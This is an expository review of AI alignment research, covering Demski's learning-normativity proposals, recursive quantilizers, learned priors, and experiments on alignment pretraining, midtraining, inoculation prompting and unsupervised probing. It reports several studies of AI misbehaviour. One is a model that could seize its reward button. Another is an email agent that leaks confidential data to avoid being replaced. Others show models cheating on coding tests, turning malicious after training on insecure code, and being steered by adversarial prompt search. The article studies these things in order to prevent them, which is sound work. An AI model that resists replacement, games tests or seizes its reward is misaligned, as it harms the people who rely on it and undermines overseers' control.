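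In a 2022 comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw two ways forward. Probabilities built from small groups of statements might be accurate enough for safety margins to cover the errors. Otherwise, something like ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) would have to succeed, so that developers could restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. *Notes on Learning the Prior* itself leaves open whether to abandon the procedure and work on interpretability instead.

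## Feedback that may be wrong at every level: Demski's proposal of 2020

Christiano's procedure relies on people to judge how plausible a text is and what it implies. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how a machine could learn if no human judgement could be fully trusted, including judgements about how to learn. He also made a first attempt at a solution.

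### Learning a language from imperfect speakers

Demski's main example is a child learning to speak. The adults around her make mistakes in their own speech. They correct some of her mistakes, miss others, and sometimes object to a sentence that was fine. The stated rules of grammar have exceptions, and linguists are still looking for better rules. Yet nearly every child learns the language, usually before anyone teaches her formal grammar.

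Demski calls correct behaviour of this sort normativity. Common usage, people's corrections and stated rules all carry a lot of information about it, but it could differ from each of them. A program trained only to imitate text would learn to make typing errors about as often as people do. People can often tell that a sentence is wrong just after producing it, so a learner that used this ability could write better than its teachers.

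A reviewer who signed as Jérémy objected in 2021 that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists, for instance, treat facts differently. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the problem remains within any one set of norms. A newspaper's back issues, editors and style guide can all be wrong about its style.

### A prior with people's mistakes in it

Demski accepts that a Bayesian can learn without a perfect standard. For example, three unchecked raters can provide strong evidence to someone with a well-founded prior about raters. But the prior has to be right. Demski thinks learning it from people would get "99% of the way there" (an informal figure), and that the rest consists of reactions that people don't themselves endorse.

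For example, people sometimes find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although adding details can only make a story less probable. A network trained on their judgements of background texts would learn the same bias towards detail. The people would reject those judgements if someone pointed out the mistake, but the network would already have learned from them.

A commenter replied that AI systems help the people in Christiano's procedure, and that some people could review the judgements of others. Demski thought this would not be enough if the whole arrangement reasoned systematically badly, because nobody could then correct it. The commenter expected that a large enough arrangement, with enough time to think, could correct itself.

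### Uncertain feedback

One way to allow for mistaken feedback is to treat it as uncertain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl each proposed a rule for this. In *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, Jacobs (2019) compares the rules using a medical test. One person in a hundred has the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease is 15.4% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. But the doctor in the example reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure that it is positive.

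A Jeffrey update takes 80% as the new probability of a positive result and averages the two answers accordingly:

0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 12.3%

Pearl's rule, called virtual evidence, uses the 80% only as a measure of how strong the evidence is. What the doctor saw is four times as probable if the result is positive as if it is negative. Positive results are rare, with a probability of 5.9% beforehand, so a likelihood ratio of 4:1 raises this to only about 20%. The probability of disease is then

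0.2 × 15.4% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 3.2%

Demski considers virtual evidence the better form for feedback. The person giving it only has to say how strongly the new evidence points one way, whereas a Jeffrey update requires them to say what the learner should believe after taking everything into account. The order of virtual evidence also doesn't matter, so ratios of 4:1 and 9:1 combine to 36:1 in either order. Two Jeffrey updates that set the same probability to 80% and 90% leave it at whichever figure came last.

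Both rules let later evidence outweigh a mistake. If a learner starts at even odds on a claim, then receives evidence of 4:1 for it and later 20:1 against it, the virtual-evidence rule leaves the odds at 5:1 against.

### Changing what the feedback meant

Outweighing old feedback is different from discovering that it was always weak evidence. Suppose a teacher ticks a sentence that had a 50% chance of being correct. When she is alert, she ticks 90% of correct sentences and 10% of incorrect ones. When she is tired, she ticks half of each. There is a 10% chance she is tired, whether or not the sentence is correct. Overall, she ticks correct sentences 86% of the time and incorrect ones 14% of the time. An engineer therefore enters the tick as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 86:14, and the learner's belief that the sentence is correct rises to 86%.

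The learner then finds out that the teacher was tired. Her tick was worthless, so the belief should return to 50%, but it stays at 86%. The update raised the probability that the sentence is correct, but the probability that the teacher was tired is still 10% whether the sentence is correct or not. Tiredness and correctness therefore remain independent, so learning that she was tired cannot change the belief about the sentence. A Jeffrey update to 86% has the same result.

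Philosophers know this problem from perception. In Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?*, someone sees what looks like a red jellybean and then notices that the lights are tinted red. She should lose her new confidence in the jellybean's colour, but if she updated directly on the colour, Jeffrey's rule gives her no reason to. Weisberg concludes that the rule is "inherently anti-holistic", meaning that it can't make the force of evidence depend on background beliefs as it should.

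Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem for Jeffrey's rule. The teacher's tick shows how a different set of possibilities can help. After the tick, the learner could assign probabilities to all four combinations:

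| | Teacher alert | Teacher tired |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence correct | 81% | 5% |
| Sentence incorrect | 9% | 5% |

If the teacher turns out to have been tired, only the right-hand column remains, and the chance that the sentence is correct goes back to 50%. This works only because someone thought of tiredness in advance. Weisberg assumes that for any evidence, some further belief would undercut it, so no finite table would cover every such belief.

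Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* proposes changing the rule instead, so that the evidence an experience provides can be conditional. Seeing a cube that looks red would be evidence that it is red if the lighting is normal, but no evidence about its colour if the lighting is a trick. Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) develops another alternative, a rule for people who learn that something is true and also change their minds about what makes it true.

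Demski wants the learner to reinterpret feedback more broadly, by considering many possible meanings and revising their probabilities. When people call something "weird", they often mean it is unusual, but sometimes they mean it is bad. If a learner decides that "fruit" and "vegetable" are poor categories, it should still keep what it learned from labels that used them. The learner therefore needs a model of how people's feedback relates to what they mean, and this model may also be wrong.

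### Judging the method

Some mistakes don't show up in the answers. Suppose a person rewards a program by pressing a button whenever it has been helpful. The program could hypothesize that reward comes from being helpful or that it comes from the button. The second hypothesis predicts rewards at least as well as the first, and better if the person sometimes presses the button by mistake, so the program can't learn the first from more rewards. A program that believes the second has a reason to seize the button. When a commenter asked whether anyone had proved that feedback on answers can't prevent this, Demski said he had found no suitable citation and gave roughly this argument.

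A person who could inspect the two hypotheses could reject the one about the button. Demski calls this process-level feedback because it concerns how a system reaches its answers. In Christiano's procedure, people judge how plausible a text is, which is also feedback on a hypothesis rather than on its predictions. In 2023, Demski proposed a test of whether such feedback adds anything to ordinary training.

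In principle, a Bayesian can accept process-level feedback by giving a rejected hypothesis a probability of zero. Demski objects that the learner wouldn't generalise from the rejection. For example, four equally likely hypotheses might form two families, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. If a person rejects A1, the probabilities of the other three must again add up to 1, so each rises from 1/4 to 1/3. A2 becomes more probable even though the other member of its family turned out to be bad. The same happens under the Solomonoff prior, where programs that begin with the same digits form a natural family. People would therefore have to find and remove every bad program themselves to make such a system safe.

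The learner could instead have beliefs about whole families. Suppose each family has an even chance of being bad, and that people judge 90% of hypotheses in a bad family to be bad and 10% in a good one. Before any verdicts, A2's chance of a bad verdict is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

If people judge A1 bad, the probability that its family is bad rises to 0.9, and A2's chance of a bad verdict becomes

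0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

B1 and B2 stay at 0.50. If the learner weights each remaining hypothesis by its chance of passing inspection, A2 falls from 25% to about 15%, while B1 and B2 rise to about 42% each. The learner can now use one verdict to learn about a hypothesis that nobody has inspected, just as someone who had learned about bags could learn from one marble from a new bag.

But this solution depends on the families and the rates, which somebody had to choose. A learner could consider several theories about which hypotheses are bad, but as Demski points out in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, those theories may be as dangerous as the hypotheses themselves. For instance, under one theory, any hypothesis that looks harmless to inspectors might count as good. If people can give feedback only on the hypotheses, they can't correct the theory.

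### Learning to learn, without a top level

The same difficulty arises with values. A programmer who can't write down what people want might have a machine learn it from their behaviour. The programmer must then specify how behaviour relates to wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how this can go wrong. Armstrong proposes giving the machine the right prior information. If the machine has to learn that information from people too, somebody must specify what counts as learning it well. Demski thinks adding each level helps, because people can give useful feedback there, but it also leaves a new level to specify. A hierarchical model avoids this only by fixing its top level.

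He therefore asks for a single learner that can accept feedback about any part of itself, including the part that interprets feedback. Since people can't teach infinitely many levels separately, the learner would have to apply lessons from one level to others. A preference for simple explanations, for instance, is useful at nearly every level.

Jérémy found none of the suggested solutions satisfactory. A preference for simplicity can itself be misapplied, and someone would have to give feedback on that. A system that judges itself depends heavily on where it starts, and two such systems might reach different conclusions. He added that a research agenda doesn't need to have solved its problems.

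Another commenter suggested starting by assuming that someone is trying to communicate. In the word game Codenames, a player who hears "blue" might think of sky and water, or of sky and sapphire. Since "weather" would have been a better clue for the first pair, "blue" probably means the second. A machine could interpret human feedback the same way. Demski agreed that his proposal lacked this idea but worried that a built-in model of communication would become another fixed level. The commenter largely accepted this and said there was essentially no theory of how a machine would get beyond its initial model.

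Demski's requirements may also conflict with Bayes' rule. If hypotheses include claims about which hypotheses are good, the learner's trust in a hypothesis may depend on its trust in that same hypothesis. An observation would change the probabilities of some hypotheses through the likelihoods, and then change the probabilities of others that those hypotheses' claims count for or against. It is unclear how to calculate the result. One commenter thought a few people working part-time for a few years could probably design a suitable system, perhaps one that keeps a log of its reasoning and has a component that reads the log and modifies the whole system, including itself. Demski agreed that the difficulty might not take years to overcome, but warned that easy solutions to each requirement might not work together.

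### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's own first attempt uses quantilizers. A quantilizer has a value function, which scores possible outputs, and a safe distribution, which produces outputs that may be mediocre but are rarely catastrophic. Choosing the highest-scoring output is risky because the value function may badly overrate it. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the safe distribution. If the safe distribution produces a catastrophe with probability c, the quantilizer's risk is at most c/q, even if every catastrophic output has a high score. With c at one in a million and q at 10%, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

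Demski proposed using quantilizers to choose value functions and safe distributions as well as outputs. In the first version, each candidate was a bundle containing an output, a value function, a safe distribution and a value of q. A quantilizer took one ingredient from each of three bundles and selected a new bundle, and this was repeated until further rounds made no difference. People could give feedback at any level by marking bundles up or down, but the rule for turning feedback into marks was fixed, so the system couldn't reinterpret the feedback. Bad initial bundles could also lead to the selection of dangerous successors that looked harmless, and then disappear, leaving people nothing to mark down.

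The revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, appeared in December 2020. It works with systems that answer questions, including questions about how to judge other such systems:

1. People supply a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a value function that takes their recorded feedback literally. The feedback includes examples of good and bad reasoning.
2. A quantilizer uses these to select systems, and a network learns to produce similar ones more cheaply.
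3. The program draws two of the new systems at random. It asks one for a better value function and the other for a better safe distribution, and quantilizes again.
4. The process repeats until another round would change nothing.

Later systems can interpret the feedback less literally. If people add a complaint, the ideal procedure starts again from the beginning with the complaint included. The literal reading then rules out systems that behave in the way people complained about, before any cleverer system can explain the complaint away. Restarting each time would be impractical, so a partly trained system might stop listening on matters where it was sure people were wrong.

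The scheme resembles amplification, but amplification keeps a person in charge of combining the answers at every step. Demski wanted people to be able to criticise that person's way of reasoning too, and the system to be able to replace it with a better one.

### How the risk accumulates

Demski soon doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point. If each round's output serves as the next round's safe distribution and q is 10%, the upper limit on the risk grows tenfold each round. A limit that starts at one in a million reaches 100% after six rounds, when it no longer guarantees anything.

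Better value functions might reduce the danger faster than repetition increases it. For example, if the first round has a risk of one in 100,000 and each later round has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below one in 50,000 however many rounds follow. Demski had no argument that the improvement would be this large. A commenter on the post suggested accepting a new system only if the current one estimates that the new one has, say, half the current one's chance of catastrophe. The commenter acknowledged that a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

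It may also be very hard to find a safe distribution. A bad value function selects a bad system, which supplies a bad value function to the next round, and nothing in the procedure automatically corrects this. There may be many systems whose values are consistent but wrong. Suppose one system in 1,000 from the safe distribution is catastrophic in this way, but finding a good one requires selecting the top one in 10,000. Then c/q is 10, which places no limit on the probability of catastrophe. The same comment proposed sampling only systems close to one that is already good, but a small change could still lead a system to prefer a disastrous one later.

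### Whether every level needs feedback

Shah discussed the revised proposal with Demski at length and asked how it would help to accept feedback at levels where people can't give any. Demski answered that the system should work out what people would say if they could keep more in mind. A warning against manipulating people, for example, applies at every level.

Shah also thought that a fixed and slightly wrong interpretation of feedback might be good enough, even for systems well beyond human ability. Noisy rationality is known to be inaccurate, but a network trained with it could still learn to interpret instructions sensibly. A system could also fall back on safe behaviour in any situation not on an approved list, and people would extend the list over time. Demski replied that noisy rationality treats the most common action as the most valued one. If most people made the same mistake on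 a puzzle, a powerful system that relied on this model would conclude that they wanted the wrong answer.

Shah and Demski didn't resolve a question about the order of feedback. Shah argued that if the order matters, bad early feedback could permanently distort how the system interprets everything later, and if it doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback. Demski thought restarting would avoid both problems, since the system would read every piece of feedback literally first and more carefully afterwards. Shah still thought the first feedback might lock in a bad interpretation, and they dropped the matter without finding the source of the misunderstanding.

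Demski conceded that a scheme like his might need a very capable and trustworthy system to begin with. Anyone who could build such a system might already have solved the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

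## A learned prior or only earlier training? The dispute since 2023

In 2023, Demski commented on *Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems*, a post that proposed a much simpler plan than his own. The plan was to give AI systems Bayesian priors that resemble people's inborn moral intuitions. The post's author hoped that these priors would guide a system less rigidly than fixed rules, and that later evidence would refine them.

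Under the plan, developers would first use experts, surveys and international law to help choose principles that many cultures share, such as respect for human life. They would then turn each principle into numbers. For respect for life, they would collect scenarios from legal cases, news stories and fiction, and ask people to rate the respect shown in each from 1 to 5. A model trained on the ratings would score new scenarios, and a threshold on the score would limit what the system may do. Developers would keep auditing the system's decisions and updating the priors.

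The post lists many ways to build such a model into a system, and describes copying weights as probably the easiest. Developers would train a small network to predict the ratings, then use its weights as the starting point for the main network. The post outlines an experiment to compare this with a random starting point, but reports no results.

For example, developers who want a diagnostic program to avoid missing serious illnesses might invent patients with random symptoms, label 80% of them "serious", and train a network on these before it sees any real records. This confuses how likely an illness is with how bad it would be to miss it. A doctor who thinks missing a serious illness is 100 times worse than ordering a needless scan should order the scan whenever the probability of illness is above about 1%, so she can be cautious without believing that 80% of her patients are seriously ill.

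One commenter objected that putting ethics into numbers is the whole problem, and that the post had assumed it was solved. The author replied that researchers already model other complicated things, such as emotions and intelligence, and that an approximation could be better than no ethics. Demski's objection would apply even if the numbers were perfect.

### Demski's reply

Demski wrote that the post's methods were existing ways of training a system on data and human feedback. Putting the results into a prior seemed to add technical difficulty for no stated benefit. He agreed that learning a prior was a valuable line of research, but thought the post had missed what distinguishes it from ordinary learning. His reply suggests three questions to ask about any such proposal:

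- Could developers use the same data to train the system directly, with similar or better results?
- Does the prior help the system interpret feedback that is ambiguous or mistaken?
- Does the prior score whole models, or only situations?

The respect-for-life score does badly on all of them. Developers with 10,000 rated scenarios could simply train the main system on the ratings.

The score also doesn't help with mistaken ratings. Suppose raters give high marks to anyone who speaks kindly, including a doctor who gently talks a patient out of treatment she needs. A model trained on the ratings will learn to do the same. The audits in the plan might catch this, but the score would give the auditors no reason to look for it.

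Finally, the score applies to scenarios. Two networks could agree with the raters on all 10,000, one because it represents whether anybody gets hurt and the other because it responds to the tone of the conversation. They would get identical scores, so a prior over networks would have to separate them by some other means, such as examining how they work.

Suppose researchers had examined 40 earlier networks, all with perfect ratings, and later learned how each behaved in emergencies. Of the 20 that tracked injuries, 18 had protected people, compared with 4 of the 20 that tracked tone. A "respect for life" score based on these records would be 90% for a new network that tracked injuries and 20% for one that tracked tone. The score would be a learned prior in Demski's sense. It applies to networks, it shows that good ratings mean little for a network that tracks tone, and the records behind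 it could not simply replace the ratings as training examples, because they are about other networks. It would also be a form of the process-level feedback that Demski wanted in 2020. Nobody yet knows how to examine a large network this reliably, and Demski called the problem challenging and important.

### The order of training

Copying the weights also raises the question of what order to train in. Developers of language models usually start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict large amounts of text, and then train it on human feedback. Demski read the post as proposing roughly the reverse, with training on human ratings first and everything else later, and said this "seems unlikely to work".

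For an exact Bayesian, the order makes no difference. Let V be the data about values, R the rest of the data, and h a hypothesis that gives each set a probability independently of the other. Then

P(h | V, R) ∝ P(h) × P(V | h) × P(R | h)

and the product is the same whichever set comes first. In the medical example, suppose the developers invent 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are seriously ill, and then collect 9,000 real records, of which 450 are serious. A program that estimates the rate by counting would arrive at 1,250 in 10,000, or 12.5%. It would reach the same figure if the real records came first, or if someone shuffled the two sets together. Calling the invented patients a prior only means that the program counted them first.

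Any benefit from teaching values first must therefore come from the ways networks depart from Bayes' rule. A network with two weights, a and b, can show such a departure. Both weights start at 0. The examples about values require a = 4, and the other examples require a + b = 10, so a = 4 and b = 6 would satisfy both requirements.

Training on the values first gives a = 4 and b = 0. Training on the other examples then raises both weights equally, to 7 and 3, and the network no longer fits the examples about values. In the opposite order, the weights go to 5 and 5, and then to 4 and 5, so the network fits the values exactly but gets the total slightly wrong. In both cases the network best fits the examples it was trained on last, which supports Demski's doubt. Alternating between the two sets brings the weights steadily closer to 4 and 6.

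But the gap of 4 between the weights remained from the early training, because the other examples specify only the total. When later training doesn't settle a question, the starting point can still determine the answer.

Putting human ratings first is also difficult in practice, because people can't usefully compare two answers from a network that has not yet learned to write.

### Human preferences during pretraining

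Before the exchange, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had tested whether feedback should wait until after pretraining. They trained small language models, with 124 million weights, on 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In one task, a classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxic language such as insults and threats. The most successful method put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, so that the model learned from both kinds. When the researchers then started each new text with the "good" marker, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers.

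They then compared feedback throughout training with feedback only late in training. In a task about leaking personal information, the average score was 0.0013 for a model with feedback throughout, 0.0018 for one with feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 for one with feedback only in the last tenth. Another program repeatedly searched for prompts that would produce leaks. It needed ten rounds to do as much damage to the first model as it did in one round to a model with late feedback.

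These models also received different amounts of feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. Korbak and colleagues concluded that good behaviour was closely tied to the amount of feedback. They had no model that received feedback only at the beginning, which is the case Demski doubted. The classifiers that provided the feedback also scored the results, so any mistakes they made would have gone unnoticed.

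### Stories about well-behaved AI

Later experiments changed the training text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model trained on a lot of text about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power might behave that way when told it is an AI. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For two of them, around 1% of the text was artificial documents, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

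The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what people would want from the system. The artificial documents covered situations similar to some of the scenarios but not others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
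| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same further training as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

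Introducing the documents about well-behaved AI early made little difference. After further training, a model that had seen them throughout its training on text chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model that had seen about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of its training on text, chose it 15.2% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two-point difference could be chance.

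The scenarios were short multiple-choice questions. The further training was mostly general chat, technical subjects and following instructions. Fewer than a tenth of its examples concerned safety, and those were mostly about other dangers, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information. The further training may have left the lessons of the documents in place because it hardly dealt with them. In that respect it resembled the examples that specified only the total of the two weights.

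In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a team led by Korbak ran a tougher test. They trained two copies of a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 340 million tokens each, one copy for each of Tice and colleagues' two sets of documents. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three then had extensive training on mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training.

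The copies still differed in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, though by less. The two that had read documents behaved about equally well on most of the chat tests, and at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acted as an agent, for example by trying to pass impossible coding tasks, the averages did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reading about misbehaviour of either kind might have made the subject more prominent to the model. They caution that they tried only one kind of document, and inserted it only after the main pretraining.

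### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with text that contained nothing harmful. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they began adding examples of refusing harmful requests and rewritten versions of harmful passages that explained the danger. In some runs, they also put a warning tag into harmful text. A comparison model saw only the safe text.

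With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the least likely to go along with harmful requests, and the model that saw only safe text was the most likely to do so before further training. When the researchers later trained the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training by accident, the model that started at 20% held up best. Starting immediately was best only when a search program used the warning tag to steer the model away from harmful text.

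Starting earlier also meant training on more safety material, but more material did not consistently make the models safer, so timing itself seems to matter. Sam and colleagues suggest that a network trained on safety material before it has learned language may learn shallow rules, while one that already has stable concepts can connect the material to them.

None of these experiments trained a network on human ratings before the rest of its training, so Demski's remark remains untested. They suggest that developers needn't save all the training on values for the end. But they give little support to putting it first, since doing it in the last 1% of training on text worked almost as well in one experiment and a delayed start often worked better in another.

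There is still an argument for acting before fine-tuning, the later training on examples of the wanted behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that a model learning to be an assistant might take on the character of an AI that is really well behaved or of one that only pretends to be. Both would act the same way during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not correct a wrong choice. The documents the model read earlier might therefore determine which character it takes on. However, a story in which an AI behaves well could also be about one that is pretending, unless it describes the AI's reasons. An exact Bayesian would also learn just as much from such documents if they came after fine-tuning. They would have to come first only if a network that had begun pretending could resist later training. Tice and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

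### Two lessons from the same cheese

A better case for a learned prior comes from experiments in which models learn different lessons from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a language model on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might like cheap, widely available things, or American things, or just those cheeses, and nothing in the conversations shows which.

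Before the cheese conversations, one copy was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. After the conversations, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly. The conversations were equally likely under both explanations, so the odds between the explanations came from the documents.

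The researchers also applied the method to a more serious problem. They placed models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data. They had first trained some of the models on documents about why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgement, and then on ordinary conversations that showed the intended values.

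| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same level. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents if the conversations included written reasoning. Lindley and Smith's shared prior for colleges was likewise most useful when each college had little data of its own.

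A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, with mixed success. Fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, and training on documents helped on most of them. But the team spent weeks without getting any benefit from documents, and early versions of the model could list the traits they had read about without reliably showing them. An early set of conversations also contained many reasonable examples of the model asking for clarification, and the model learned to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

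### Asking for the flaw

Inoculation prompting also changes what a model learns, by adding an instruction to the training examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* on training data with a known flaw, such as programs that pass the tests supplied with a task but fail on anything else. Training on such programs normally teaches a model to cheat, but it learns much less of the habit if the request in each example explicitly asks for a program that only passes the tests. The method worked in four settings without much loss of the desired skills, and it worked better with instructions that already produced the flaw well before training.

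Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose a model either cheats in general or cheats only when asked, and the initial odds are 99:1 that it cheats only when asked. If a model that cheats in general writes such a program 90% of the time, and one that cheats only when asked does so unasked 10% of the time, each example without the instruction multiplies the odds of general cheating by 9. Ten examples multiply them by about 3.5 billion. If the examples include an instruction that makes both kinds of model cheat 90% of the time, they don't change the odds. If a weaker instruction makes the second kind cheat only 45% of the time, each example doubles the odds of general cheating. Ten examples then multiply them by 1,024, which makes general cheating the more likely explanation.

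The instruction doesn't prevent the model from learning the behaviour. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on code with security holes, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. When tested without such an instruction, the finished models rarely misbehaved. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, as the calculation would predict. But telling them that they write insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some extent.

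*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way also gave malicious answers under some harmless instructions, including one to pay attention to the tone and context of a post. The models had apparently learned to misbehave under a much wider range of conditions than the training instruction described. A developer who tested them only without instructions could easily miss the misbehavior.

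### Which results pass

By Demski's standards, most of the work on pretraining is direct training at an earlier stage. Korbak and colleagues used a classifier's scores for sentences and treated its mistakes as correct. The documents in the other pretraining experiments showed models how to behave, but not how to correct misleading feedback. Tice and colleagues use the phrase "alignment prior", but they mean the mix of good and bad behaviour that a model shows when it plays a given role. This describes one network's behaviour in various situations, whereas Demski wanted a score for comparing networks.

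The cheese experiment meets the test for ambiguous feedback, because identical conversations taught different values depending on what the model had read beforehand. It also provides reasonable evidence that the conversations alone would not have been enough, although in the email tests more conversations closed the gap for one model. Inoculation prompting comes closest to dealing with mistaken feedback, since a model learns a worse lesson from the same flawed programs without the prompt.

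In both cases, though, the developers already knew the right interpretation and wrote it down. They knew which value the cheese was supposed to stand for and which flaw was in the code. A system that had learned from earlier, checked cases how feedback goes wrong could apply that knowledge to a flaw nobody had named, but neither method does this.

The experiments all score models by their behaviour, not by examining the networks themselves. To tell the network that tracks injuries from the one that tracks tone, the researchers would have to find a situation in which the two behave differently and know which behaviour was right.

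## Experiments on learning without correct labels, since 2022

Researchers who don't know which behaviour is right may still be able to find out what a network represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to do this without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

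### Finding an axis

A program turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and records the network's internal activity on each. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that converts this activity into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p and q, its penalty is

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 50% for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

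But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01. A probe that labels every statement wrongly does as well as an accurate one, just as the radiologists' ratings also fitted a mirror-image account. CCS can therefore separate true statements from false ones, but it can't identify which group is true.

The experiments used correct labels to decide which of a probe's two directions meant "true". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) followed the original paper in scoring both directions against the correct answers and reporting the better score. Choosing between two directions requires very little information from the labels. If a probe must be right either 80% or 20% of the time, and it gets eight out of ten checked statements right, the odds are 4,096:1 that it points the right way. But reporting the better score also means that a worthless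 probe never appears to do worse than chance.

Knowing which end of the probe's axis means "true" doesn't help if the axis tracks something other than truth. Before fitting the probe, CCS subtracts the average activity for all the "yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for "no", because otherwise the probe might detect only which word was present. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then assumes the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that this assumption can fail, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When a character in the prompt agreed with some of the answers, CCS could find the character's opinion instead of the truth. The opinion satisfies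 the penalty just as well, since someone who agrees with "yes" disagrees with "no". If the character is right half the time, the probe is 50% accurate whichever end is taken to mean "true".

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, starts from labels that are partly wrong. A small model labels some examples, and researchers fine-tune a larger model on them to see whether it becomes more accurate than its teacher. They measure the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

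(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

The direction of learning comes partly from the teacher's labels and partly from the larger model's existing tendencies. The student will probably ignore the teacher's mistakes if they follow no pattern. But if the teacher always prefers longer answers, the student can learn that preference as easily as anything else. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate the ceiling, so they can measure success only on questions people can already answer.

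### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues dispensed with the teacher altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(label | example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate each probability, the program shows the model the other labelled examples and asks for the missing label. Contradictions are simple cases, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. Without that part of the score, the search could do well by giving every example the same label, which almost always happened on one of the tasks.

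There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
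4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it still sometimes accepts, but less and less often as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, the program at first accepts about 37% of changes that lower the score by 10. After a thousand steps, it accepts about 0.04% of them.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The tasks were checking solutions to school mathematics problems, recognising true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and guessing which of two blog posts a man had written.

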